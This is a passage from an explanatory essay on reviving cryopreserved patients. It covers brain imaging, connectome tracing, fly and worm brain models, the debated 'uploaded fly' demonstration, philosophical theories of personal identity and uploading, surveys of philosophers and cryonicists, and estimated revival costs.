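Imaging time is a bigger problem than storage. The mouse sample took 2.5 years of microscope time, so a human brain would take more than three million years at the same speed. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, which estimated that 20 electron microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in about five years. This implies microscopes roughly ten times as fast, but a human brain would still need about 300,000 microscope-years.

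Light microscopes may offer a way round this. In expansion microscopy, researchers embed tissue in a gel that then swells, pulling neighbouring structures far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) showed that light microscopy can map neurons and their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues put the resolution of the best expansion methods at about 20 nanometres, which is enough to trace the densely packed fibres in mouse cortex. These methods also keep labels for particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show. Other light microscopes have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but at lower resolution. Nobody has yet achieved both the speed and the detail across a whole mammalian brain.

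X-ray microscopes can image much thicker pieces of tissue, so a team would need fewer cuts. They have resolved individual synapses, but only under specialised laboratory conditions.

A team would have only one attempt at scanning each patient, whichever microscope it used. Bae's team could select a stretch of its sample, 0.8 millimetres thick, in which no two neighbouring slices were missing. Even in that stretch, large folds in the slices were the main cause of tracing errors. A team scanning a patient, by contrast, would have to use the whole brain, including the parts damaged by ice or blocked vessels.

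### Tracing the neurons

Once the images are lined up, software marks out each cell and follows its fibres from slice to slice. It makes two main kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins two separate neurons. Merge errors seem especially dangerous for an emulation, because one mistake can give a neuron thousands of connections it never had.

In the mouse sample, the software found 524 million synapses. Tests on small regions suggest that 96% of these were real but that the software missed 11% of the real synapses. By September 2024, people and programs had made more than a million corrections, but the axons of only 1,433 of the 84,035 separately identified neurons had been proofread.

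Even a carefully corrected neuron can have many unknown partners. Bae and colleagues describe one with 1,412 output synapses, of which only 1,053 led to an object with a single cell nucleus. The rest led to loose fragments, such as the heads of dendritic spines, that the software hadn't attached to any cell.

Tracing is improving quickly, though. Google's PATHFINDER, introduced in 2025, identifies short stretches of nerve fibre, then joins them into whole neurons. It made about a tenth as many errors on mouse axons as earlier systems. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes that experts could not tell from real ones. This reduced errors by a further 4.4%, which Google's researchers say would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain.

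If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, fully proofreading a mouse brain would take about 157 ÷ 0.044, or 3,600 person-years. Januszewski and Rieger describe a human brain as a thousand times larger, so proofreading one would take roughly 3.6 million person-years.

People may not have to do most of that proofreading. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 700,000 expert decisions about fly, zebrafish, mouse and human tissue. The model matched human accuracy at correcting split errors and identifying merge errors. Of the obstacles to emulation, the shortage of human proofreaders now looks like one of the easiest to remove.

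But proofreading that matches human accuracy can still leave errors. *Autoproof* (2025), which describes another automated proofreading system, calls it intractable to ensure that an entire segmentation is correct. Researchers instead aim for a certain level of completeness, and nobody knows what level a patient would need.

E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation that develops brain-mapping tools, has a promising shortcut for tracing neurons. It makes each cell produce its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode and lets software match pieces of the same neuron even across a gap. But cells must be alive to make the proteins, so the method won't help people who are already in storage. Their brains contain only the differences between cells that existed before death.

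The existing maps also come from much better tissue than most patients have. Software that traces a healthy mouse axon might fail on a human fibre that dehydration has pressed against its neighbours.

### From wiring to activity

A finished map shows which neurons connect, but not what they do. The best evidence of how useful a map alone can be comes from the fruit fly. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the publication of the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Researchers had already mapped a female fly's brain, and in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned that map into a working model.

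Shiu's team treated every neuron as the same simple device. It adds up the signals that reach it, slowly loses charge, and fires when the charge passes a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how the team set the strength of the connections. In simplified form, the input to neuron i at any moment is

input to i = w × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼsⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if neuron j inhibits its targets, and sⱼ is 1 if neuron j has just fired and 0 if it hasn't. The constant w is the same for the entire brain, and the team found it by trial and error. The minus signs came from software that inferred each neuron's chemical messenger from the electron microscope images.

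This model of the brain is very crude, but it worked surprisingly well. It predicted which neurons would respond to particular stimuli and identified pathways that flies use for feeding and grooming. Together with Janne Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's motion vision, it is the best evidence that wiring alone contains a lot of information about function.

The roundworm provides the best evidence on the other side. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift away from the synapse and affect any cell with a matching receptor. Researchers have identified 461 matching peptide-receptor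 pairs in the worm. Many of the fast effects that Randi's team measured seemed to depend on the packets that release such molecules, so this signalling isn't just a slow background influence.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Shiu's model did well on a few strong pathways linked to well-studied behaviour, while Randi's experiment covered a large share of all possible pairs of neurons. Wiring could predict signals along a brain's main pathways well but predict other signals poorly.

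The fly result is also less relevant to patients than it first appears. Flies' brains are wired very similarly to one another, and Mineault notes that learning shapes function much more in the mammalian cortex. Every healthy fly feeds and grooms, whereas a patient most wants to keep what distinguishes them from other people.

Researchers plan to close the gap by studying brains in which they have measured both structure and activity. Bae's team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the mouse sample while the mouse watched videos, before the tissue was cut up. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that includes both kinds of measurement for the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. If researchers can learn from such animals how a neuron's appearance relates to its behaviour, they could apply the rules to a brain whose activity nobody recorded, which is essential for preserved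 patients. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* shows that a network can learn a great deal about mouse neurons from recordings, but nobody can make those recordings from a stored brain.

### Molecules that the map leaves out

According to Mineault, a wiring map doesn't include the strength of each synapse, the time a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of each neuron. These depend heavily on receptors and ion channels, which fixation should mostly keep in place but can make harder to label.

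A brain vitrified without aldehydes avoids this problem. But current methods for mapping synapses start with fixation, so a team would have to fix the brain on warming, as Gregory Fahy's group did with its rabbit brains, or invent a way to scan it cold. Shrinkage would also make it harder to tell which fibre a receptor belonged to. Brains vitrified without aldehydes may therefore be better for reading molecules but worse for tracing fibres, although nobody has directly compared them with aldehyde-fixed brains.

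Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and many neuropeptides, are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Some of the loose molecules probably wash out during hours of perfusion, but that may not matter much, because their levels constantly change in a living person without erasing memories. The lasting information is which neurons make each chemical and which have receptors for it. Proteins and RNA in the preserved cells could reveal this, if they survive. An electron microscope can show the packets that hold neuropeptides, but can't reliably show which peptides are inside.

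Learning rules describe how synapses change with experience. An emulation with the right connections but no learning rules might remember its past but be unable to form lasting new memories. No still image shows these rules directly, but they are probably similar enough between people for researchers to work them out from living brains. Januszewski and Jain describe a step in this direction, a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map of part of the hindbrain with other data to model how the circuit learns.

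All this is a strong reason not to scan patients early. A team that scanned a brain before anyone knew which molecules mattered could destroy the only copy of the information it needed. If the brain is in good storage, scanning can wait until researchers have built working emulations of animals and know what to measure.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a brain-emulation start-up, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a display of flickering neurons beside a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious.

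Eon connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body with 87 joints. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered virtual dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons. It ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds, then read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Some of these neurons stood for "go forward", others for "turn", "groom" or "feed". The body then moved for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeated.

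Separate programs, which other researchers had trained to imitate real flies, turned the brain model's commands into leg movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, but Eon's model left them out. The company set by hand how strongly some command neurons affected the body. It called the visual activity in its video somewhat "decorative", because that activity had little effect on behaviour. The model also largely lacked learning, hunger and hormones.

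*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the most telling criticism, which is that a short set of rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video with no brain model at all. The video therefore can't show whether the model worked anything like a fly's brain. Eon could test this by switching off particular neurons in the model and checking whether the virtual fly failed in the same ways as real flies with those neurons disabled.

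The male fly map that Google's researchers announced in September includes the nerve cord, whose absence was one of the main gaps in Eon's model. The map also prompted many online demonstrations in which "fly brains" appeared to play video games. Mineault looked for the code behind them and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly seemed to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, but its maker said that it had been overtrained on a single track and couldn't play others. In some of the rest, a flexible program trained on top of the map was mainly responsible for the performance.

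The missing nerve cord is relevant to people who preserve only a head or a brain, because most of their spinal cord will be gone. An emulation would need a standard substitute to turn the brain's commands into movement. That might be acceptable, since few people think their identity lies in their spinal cord. But the person might have to relearn how to walk, as with a replacement body.

### Running and testing a human emulation

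Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse brain in real time would require about 10¹⁴ calculations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One advanced graphics processor is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Scaling the memory by that factor gives 1.2 to 2.5 petabytes, the memory of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 such processors.

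AI companies already run larger clusters than that. The real requirement is probably higher, because human neurons have more synapses and the processors would have to exchange signals very quickly. The requirement could be enormously higher if an emulation had to track individual molecules.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now see human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", probably a few decades away. This prediction is better supported than the same prediction about medical nanorobots, because researchers have already cut, imaged, traced and modelled small brains. But they still can't reliably infer function from structure, even in a worm with 300 neurons, and nobody can predict when they will be able to.

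Testing an emulation of a particular person would be difficult too. With an animal, researchers can record the brain's activity before preserving it and check whether the emulation behaves the same way. But even in animals, no method has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once while detecting each neuron's individual signals. Networks trained on recordings from worms have predicted the worms' neural activity only about 20 seconds ahead.

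Most patients will have no detailed recordings of their brain activity, so testers would have to ask the emulation about the patient's life and compare its answers with what documents and relatives could confirm. A model trained on the patient's emails could pass many such tests without using any data from the brain. Useful questions would therefore be about events that testers could confirm independently but that did not appear in any data, other than the brain scan, used to build or correct the emulation.

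Researchers could test the whole process much sooner by extending the Brain Preservation Foundation's proposed blind test of memory decoding. The second team would emulate the preserved brains instead of only reading images of them. Worms trained to like the smell of almonds would be a good place to start. If emulations of trained worms moved towards the smell more strongly than emulations of untrained worms, a memory would have survived preservation, scanning and emulation. Nobody has done this with any animal.

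## Whether the person revived would be the person preserved

Even if an emulation of a worm kept the worm's memory, it would be unclear whether the worm itself had survived. The same doubt applies to people, because someone could wake with all of a patient's memories and still be a new person. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) illustrates this with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

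Suppose a woman called Ruth enters storage at 80. She, or someone like her, might come back in any of these ways.

1. Doctors warm and heal her original brain after a century.
2. They heal the brain, but most of its matter is new.
3. They repair it partly by guesswork, and half her memories are gone.
4. Machines destroy the brain while scanning it, then build a new living brain from the scan.
5. A team scans the brain and runs one emulation.
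6. The team runs two emulations from the same scan.
7. Nobody has her brain, and a future AI system reconstructs her from letters and recordings.

Biological theories hold that Ruth survives only if her living body, or at least her brain, continues. Psychological theories require the later person's memories, character and intentions to resemble Ruth's and to depend causally on them, much as Ruth's own do from one day to the next. Closest-continuer theories, associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick, hold that Ruth survives as whoever most closely continues her, provided the connection is close enough.

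Michael Cerullo, who works with the Brain Preservation Foundation, defends branching identity, a psychological theory that allows one person's consciousness to continue in several later people. Other philosophers believe survival depends on a further fact, such as whether the same subject of experience, perhaps a soul, is still there.

The table shows what each theory seems to imply about whether the result would be Ruth. It assumes that emulations can be conscious.

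| Case | Biological continuity | Psychological continuity | Closest continuer | Branching identity | Continuing subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original brain healed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the subject can outlast the gap |
| 2. Mostly new matter | yes, if replaced bit by bit | yes | yes | yes | probably |
| 3. Half the memories lost | yes, with amnesia | to a degree | yes, if close enough | borderline | yes, with amnesia |
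| 4. New brain from a scan | no | yes | yes | yes | disputed |
| 5. One emulation | no | yes | yes | yes | disputed |
| 6. Two emulations | neither | neither, but Parfit thinks both keep what matters | neither, if they tie | both | at most one |
| 7. Rebuilt from records | no | only as far as the records capture her | possibly | only if they capture half her mind | disputed |

### A century without activity

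Chalmers compares reactivating a preserved brain to waking from a long coma, and finds it natural to say the original person survives. The comparison is a little generous, because a comatose brain is still alive. Deep cooling during surgery is a closer comparison, since patients wake after their EEGs have gone flat.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks survival requires an unbroken stream of consciousness. If it did, those patients would have died on the operating table, and a dreamless sleep might be fatal too. A defender could say that only the brain's capacity for consciousness has to continue. But a brain at −196°C has that capacity only in the sense that someone might one day repair it, and it is unclear whether that is enough. The length of the gap seems less important. Almost nothing happens in a vitrified brain, so if a person can survive an hour of complete inactivity, they can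 probably survive a century of it.

Biological theories raise a different question, about how much of Ruth has to be stored. The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that people appear to be animals, since the animal in the mirror is the same size as the person looking into it and behaves the same way. If Ruth is an animal, her brain is one of her organs, and keeping it alive might not keep Ruth alive, just as keeping her kidney alive would not. Olson notes that a few philosophers think people are brains, in which case preserving the brain alone would be enough.

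The choice between storing a whole body and storing only a head is partly philosophical. McKenzie and colleagues report that many people in the field feel strongly that personal identity depends on preserving the whole body.

### Dead or inactive in the meantime

Whether a preserved patient is dead doesn't settle whether the person revived would be the same person. People sometimes argue that the patient is dead, so whoever wakes up must be someone else, or that the patient isn't really dead, so whoever wakes up must be the same person.

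American law generally follows a model act that defines death as the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or of all brain function. *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death* (Blog of the APA, 2024) argues that such definitions settle practical problems and may not get the facts right, but it calls the requirement of irreversibility compelling. Ruth's condition is irreversible with present technology, but if "irreversible" means that no future technology could undo it, she may not be dead. The article points out that under the information-theoretic definition, patients whose information survives are still alive.

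In *The Terminus of the Self*, Max More defends calling people in storage "patients" on similar grounds. He starts from psychological reductionism, which he equates with the view that a person's identity consists in information, and denies that these people are dead in the sense of never being able to return.

"Inactive" seems a better word than "alive" for a brain with no metabolism. Frozen embryos also need a category between alive and dead. They don't grow or use energy, but nobody calls them dead if thawing would restart them. Clinics can already thaw embryos, but nobody knows whether Ruth's condition is more like an embryo's or a corpse's. By the information-theoretic standard, the nine patients who thawed in the vault at Chatsworth may have died years after their death certificates were issued. Or they may have been dead before they thawed, because freezing had already destroyed too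 much.

Jason Eberl's *Potentiality, Possibility, and the Irreversibility of Death* (2008) reaches the opposite verdict, drawing on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, for whom a soul is what makes a human body alive. Eberl argues that a cryopreserved corpse does not have "life potentially in it", so the soul has left. He doesn't treat this as proof that revival is impossible. If it worked, the person would have died and then come back to life.

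Ruth could therefore be dead now and come back later, at least on Eberl's view. It is also possible that she is only inactive now, but that the team that scanned her made a different person and she never comes back.

### How much of the matter can be new

A healed brain could contain very little of its original matter. By Olson's test, a material thing can survive the replacement of all its parts over time, but not all at once. Proteins in living brains are constantly replaced, which nobody thinks is fatal, so living brains pass this test.

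Freitas's most drastic repair methods give different results under this test. Rebuilding the body slice by slice looks like ordinary replacement, only faster. But if machines discarded every atom before building a corrected copy, Ruth's body would be gone before the new one existed, and Olson would say Ruth was gone too.

Merkle's method is harder to classify because it can reuse the original atoms. Olson suspects that a material thing also has to cause its own continued existence, with only partial help from outside. But Merkle's machines would do all the work of turning stored molecules back into a brain. If Olson is right, insisting on her original atoms wouldn't help Ruth, and her survival would depend on whether enough of her brain stayed together throughout the repair.

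### When half the memories are gone

A biological theorist can simply say that Ruth, in the third case, has woken up with severe amnesia, as people sometimes do after a head injury. The case is harder for psychological theories, because on those theories the memories she has lost are part of what makes her the same person.

McKenzie and colleagues don't say how much structure a brain can lose before the repaired person is no longer the original. The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Cryonics" (2021) says a successful revival must restore "a significant portion" of a person's mental states, memories and psychological characteristics, which leaves the threshold vague.

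Cerullo proposes that consciousness continues in anyone who has at least half of the original person's psychological structure. He bases this on patients who remain conscious, and seem to remain themselves, after surgeons remove or disconnect one side of the brain. These patients are evidence that half a brain can be enough, but they don't show that 49% would be too little. Memories are only part of a person's psychology, so Ruth might lose half of her memories but keep her language, temper and way of telling a joke, which could put her well above Cerullo's threshold.

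An exact line between surviving and not surviving seems implausible, since forgetting one more birthday can't turn Ruth into a different person. The alternative is that survival comes in degrees. Many people find this hard to accept because they expect either to wake up or not to. But families of people with dementia already experience something similar, and often say that part of the person has gone.

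Invented memories add nothing to psychological continuity. If a repair computer gives Ruth a made-up memory of a childhood holiday, that memory has no causal connection to anything she remembered before, even if she happened to take such a holiday. This is another reason to leave gaps where the evidence is weak. Ruth would be just as continuous with her former self, and she'd know which parts of her life were missing.

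### From repair to copying

In the fourth case, nothing physical passes from the old brain to the new one. Philosophers have long discussed this as teletransportation, in which a machine records a person's exact structure, destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter. An emulation also changes what the brain is made of. Chalmers treats emulation and teletransportation as closely related, provided emulations are conscious.

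His main argument for survival starts with an imagined case in which surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month, for 100 months, with silicon circuits that work in exactly the same way.

1. Each month's patient is the same person as the previous month's.
2. If that is true of every month, the fully silicon patient at the end is the original man.
3. Therefore he survives the whole process.

An opponent of the first premise has to say that some small replacement kills the man. Chalmers points out that the surgeons could replace one neuron at a time, and that if such a small change could kill him, the everyday death of brain cells would look dangerous too. The strongest objection is that many small steps can add up to a large change, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain, so perhaps the man survives a little less each month. Chalmers replies that it is unclear why anyone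 should think the man is slowly dying, since the matter in everyone's brain is also gradually replaced.

He then speeds the process up. If the man survives replacement over years, he should survive it over hours, and then over minutes. Replacing the whole brain at once is the limit of this series. So if it is hard to say why a person would survive replacement over seconds but not in an instant, a person should survive instant uploading too. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), also reject the common view that gradual replacement preserves a person while scanning and copying kills one.

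Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages preserve identity. A ship whose owner replaces its planks one by one is plausibly the same ship, but an exact duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. He is "genuinely unsure" whether instant destructive uploading is survival, though he leans towards thinking it is. He is much more confident about gradual uploading, especially if the person stays conscious throughout.

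A stored brain is not conscious, so Ruth could undergo the version Chalmers trusts most, gradual replacement while conscious, only if doctors first revived her original brain, as he suggests. By then she would no longer need emulation to leave storage. Machines could gradually replace a stored brain while it was inactive, but the argument from continuous consciousness would not apply.

Olson objects to uploading on the grounds that a material thing can't be sent as information, just as a shoe can't be sent by telegraph. Whether or not a scan destroys Ruth's brain, it doesn't move the brain into a computer. In support, he imagines two societies that own a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself back, to attract visitors. The British society wants only a replica to answer questions, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough for philosophy.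 Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan, so if scanning can bring back the original, there seems to be no difference between an original and a copy.

One possible answer is that the difference between an original and a copy matters less for people than for museum pieces. *You Survive Teletransportation* argues that teletransportation does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary survival. But the author accepts that the argument may instead show that people have little selfish reason to care about survival at all, in which case they would also have little selfish reason to pay for cryonics.

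### Two emulations

If a team can run one emulation from a scan, it can run two. The best-known argument against survival by copying is based on this possibility, and in Ruth's case it goes as follows.

1. If a single emulation would be Ruth, then two emulations made in the same way would each be Ruth.
2. If each of them is Ruth, they are the same person as each other.
3. They are not the same person. The team could switch one off while the other carried on talking.
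4. Therefore a single emulation would not be Ruth.

The second step relies on the logical rule that if x = y and x = z, then y = z. A biological theorist can accept the whole argument, but everyone else has to reject a step or explain why the conclusion doesn't matter.

Many psychological theorists reject step 1. They say that psychological continuity makes a later person Ruth only if it doesn't branch, so a single emulation would be Ruth, but if there were two, neither would be. Closest-continuer theorists say much the same about two equally close continuers. Olson objects that this is arbitrary, because starting the second emulation has no effect on the first. Suppose one emulation has lived as Ruth for 30 years when somebody finds a backup of the scan and runs it. On the non-branching view, the first emulation would stop being Ruth without noticing anything, which would be very strange.

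Supporters could reply that continuation sometimes does depend on rivals. When a club splits, whether one group counts as the old club may depend on what happened to the other. Chalmers anticipates this kind of comparison when he says that which ship is the original may be partly a matter of words, but personal survival seems to go deeper.

Anyone who follows the philosopher David Lewis, who thought of people as extended through time, would reject step 2. If he is right, two people were present all along, and they shared their early years as two railway lines can share a stretch of track. Olson thinks this may be the best way to defend uploading. On this view, though, the number of people in Ruth's hospital bed depends on what a computing team does a century later.

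Cerullo also rejects step 2, because he thinks consciousness can continue along two branches without making them one person. His evidence again comes from surgery. A patient can survive with only the left or right half of the brain, so it would be odd if keeping both halves, separated, ended the patient's existence. An article from Carboncopies extends the idea to someone who is awake during a harmless scan. It argues that this person's stream of consciousness branches into both the old brain and the new one, though many people assume it stays in the old one.

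It is hard to say what Ruth should expect if Cerullo is right. She wouldn't see two rooms at once, because neither emulation would share the other's experiences. Cerullo replies that people can't picture four-dimensional space either, and that intuition is a poor guide to situations nobody has experienced. This answers the objection that branching is impossible, but gives little reason to believe it happens.

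Step 3 is false if a person is a pattern. Two paper copies of *Moby-Dick* are the same book, and two computers might contain the same Ruth. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* allows for branching by distinguishing a type, such as the book, from its instances, such as the paper copies. Jonah Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects like the book, and that Chalmers's defence fails because he doesn't treat them as such. Olson replies that patterns such as the text of *Moby-Dick* don't change, whereas Ruth falls asleep and wakes up. A physical copy can change, but then a person resembles the copy rather than the pattern, and there are two copies.

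As Chalmers presents it, Derek Parfit's answer is that neither emulation would be identical to Ruth, but each would be related to her through memory and character in the way that matters in ordinary survival. On this view, having two successors instead of one would not be like dying. Chalmers considers this the best reply available to someone optimistic about uploading.

Olson tests whether uploading preserves what matters by imagining kidnappers who will scan his brain without harming it, create an emulation, and then torture either the emulation or the man with his body. If uploading does preserve what matters, he should have no selfish preference between them. But he'd much rather they tortured the emulation, and he suspects most people would agree.

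This is a strong objection, but it depends on a reaction that Olson admits could be mistaken. People have had a lifetime of practice at caring about the body they wake up in and none at caring about an emulation. The test is also less clear for Ruth, because if a destructive scan leads to two emulations, neither has her old body and she has no obvious reason to favour one. But her indifference wouldn't show that she had a selfish reason to care about either.

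The kidnapping story would apply directly if a team scanned Ruth's brain without harming it, ran the emulation and later healed the brain. Chalmers says an optimist might see two survivors here, while a pessimist could say that only the woman with the healed brain was Ruth. McKenzie and colleagues describe another disagreement, among people who accept emulation. Some think each branch immediately becomes a separate person, so deleting one would be a death. Others think identity lies mainly in memories, so deleting a branch might be permissible if the memories persist elsewhere.

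### Whether an emulation would be conscious

An emulation could be conscious and still be a different person, as a twin is. But if it isn't conscious, it hardly matters whose memories it has. Chalmers distinguishes biological theories, on which only living things can be conscious, from functionalist theories, on which anything with the right causal organisation can be. He favours functionalism, partly because nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness any better than how a computer would.

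His argument again uses gradual replacement, in which surgeons swap each neuron for a device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The patient's behaviour therefore can't change, and at the end the brain is entirely artificial. There are three possibilities for the patient's consciousness.

- It vanishes suddenly. Then a single neuron, or some even smaller part, must make the difference between full consciousness and none, which seems extremely unlikely.
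- It fades. At some stage the patient might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. This patient would be reasoning normally but be badly wrong about their own experience.
- It stays the same. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible.

Critics can attack the second possibility. People do make large mistakes about their own experience. Some patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind because of brain damage, insist that they can see. But their thinking is clearly impaired as well as their sight. They bump into furniture and can't describe what is in front of them, while the patient in Chalmers's story would pass every test.

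The argument's weak point is that the devices guarantee normal behaviour whether or not the patient is conscious, so the patient's reports are not independent evidence of consciousness. Chalmers accepts that it is logically possible for the process to turn people into zombies, beings that behave normally but experience nothing. He expects that few people would take this possibility seriously once they had friends with partly artificial brains. He is probably right, but what people believe doesn't settle whether their friends are conscious.

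Massimo Pigliucci directly criticises Chalmers's position in *Mind uploading* (2014), and IEET identifies consciousness and identity as the two central issues in their debate. A biological theorist might say that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers uses the same example, but he replies that wetness depends on what something is made of, while consciousness depends on how it is organised. He supports this claim about consciousness with the gradual-replacement argument.

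Even if the argument works, it covers only perfect duplicates. Chalmers assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, but researchers can't yet do this even for a worm's neurons. Ruth's emulation would contain errors and inferred parts, and it would probably run as software on shared processors, without a separate device for each neuron. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some people think a real revival might need neuromorphic hardware, which is built to work more like a brain.

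### Reconstruction without a brain

Chalmers considers whether a superintelligent AI might rebuild people who leave no brain behind, using their writings, video, genetic material, medical scans and the testimony of friends. He thinks even limited records might be enough to reconstruct much of a person, because human brains have so much in common.

If Ruth left enough letters to fill four books, they would contain roughly 1% of a lifetime's memories, which Landauer estimated would fill 400 books, and some of that would be small talk. Video contains far more data, but most of it is about how she looked and sounded. The AI would have to guess nearly all her private memories, and nobody could check the guesses.

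Psychological theories of identity don't rule out, in principle, that a person could survive by being reconstructed from records. Ruth's letters came from her mind, so a memory rebuilt from one of them has an indirect causal link to her own. Chalmers says that people who accept uploading from a brain scan as survival will probably take a similar view of reconstruction. That seems reasonable for a near-perfect reconstruction, but one made from ordinary records would be more like a well-researched imitation of the person.

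Records may be more useful for checking and completing what survives in a damaged brain. If Ruth's brain still holds most of a memory and her diary confirms the rest, the restored memory depends on both her brain and her own written account. But a memory taken entirely from the diary might feel to her like something she had read.

### What philosophers and cryonicists believe

Philosophers disagree about these questions. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 40.1% accepted or leaned towards the view that teletransportation is death, and 35.2% towards survival. Among a smaller group who answered a question about replacing the brain with a digital emulation, 54.2% chose death and 27.5% survival. Philosophers therefore seem more doubtful that a person would survive as an emulation than with a rebuilt living brain.

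Their answers depend heavily on their theory of identity. In the 2009 version of the survey, which Chalmers cites, supporters of psychological theories favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of biological theories favoured death by 70% to 12%. Neither side can claim the backing of experts, and the figures don't show which side is right.

Cryonicists are divided too. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, by Max Marty, asked whether a digital copy made by destructive scanning would be "you" in the ways that matter, and about half the respondents said yes. About 45% said nothing non-organic could be conscious, even in principle. If those people also rejected uploading, nearly everyone who thought an emulation could be conscious also thought it could be them. Cryonicists' main doubt would then be whether an emulation could be conscious, whereas many philosophers doubt that the person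 would survive even if the new brain were alive.

In another question, Marty asked respondents how much they would care about various later versions of themselves. About 43% said they would care as much about their uploaded self in 200 years as about themselves now. Marty found this baffling, since most people care less about their own distant future even without uploading. He also asked respondents to imagine waking in 250 years and learning that someone had copied their mind to run space probes and do other menial work. Of those who found this plausible, a third said it would bother them a lot.

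The survey's 244 respondents came largely from online communities, and Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We’ve Learned About Cryonicists* warns that they were not a perfect scientific sample. A separate study of 316 people, *Worldwide Cryonics Attitudes About the Body, Cryopreservation, and Revival*, reports that its respondents considered personal identity malleable.

Chalmers notes that views like these can affect the instructions a patient leaves. Someone who thinks they would survive only in their original brain should forbid destructive scanning and accept that repair may never happen. Someone who would be content with an emulation can allow either repair or scanning, but should still ask the team not to scan while repair looks likely.

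A revived patient's own opinion won't show whether the choice was right, because an emulation would inherit that opinion from the person preserved. One practitioner quoted by McKenzie and colleagues observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, while one of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn what it was. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, connect uploading with the social construction of identity. In practice, relatives and courts might well decide whom to treat as Ruth, but they could give the emulation her name and savings without knowing whether it was her.

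## What revival would cost, and how biotechnology and AI could lower the price

Someone has to pay for Ruth's revival, so her savings matter well before a court has to decide who owns them. Nobody can quote a price because the procedure doesn't exist, but researchers have published costs for mapping brain tissue, and a few people have estimated what it would take to scan a whole human brain.

Inventing a method is a one-time cost that every patient who uses it can share. Treating each patient then costs something more. If development costs D, N patients share it, and each treatment costs c, the full price per patient is

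D/N + c

If development cost $10 billion, each of the roughly 650 people now in storage would owe about $15 million. If a million people eventually used the method, the share would fall to $10,000 each. If governments had already paid for the research as ordinary neuroscience or medicine, patients might owe nothing for development, but they would still have to pay the cost of their own revival.

### What the money would buy

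The most detailed estimates are for emulation. The table draws on Schons, on *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), and on a 2026 blog post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, whose author used the AI model Claude for many of the calculations.

| Expense | How often | Rough estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulating a brain of under a million neurons | once | $100 million | Schons |
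| First convincing mouse emulation | once | $1 billion | Schons |
| Learning how neurons change with experience | probably once | $100 million to $10 billion | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* |
| Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes | per patient | $100 billion | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* |
| Scanning a human brain with improved light microscopes | per patient | $4 billion | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* |
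| Storing the images, uncompressed | per patient | $2.3 billion | *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* |
| Running the emulation in real time | per hour | $40,000 | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* |

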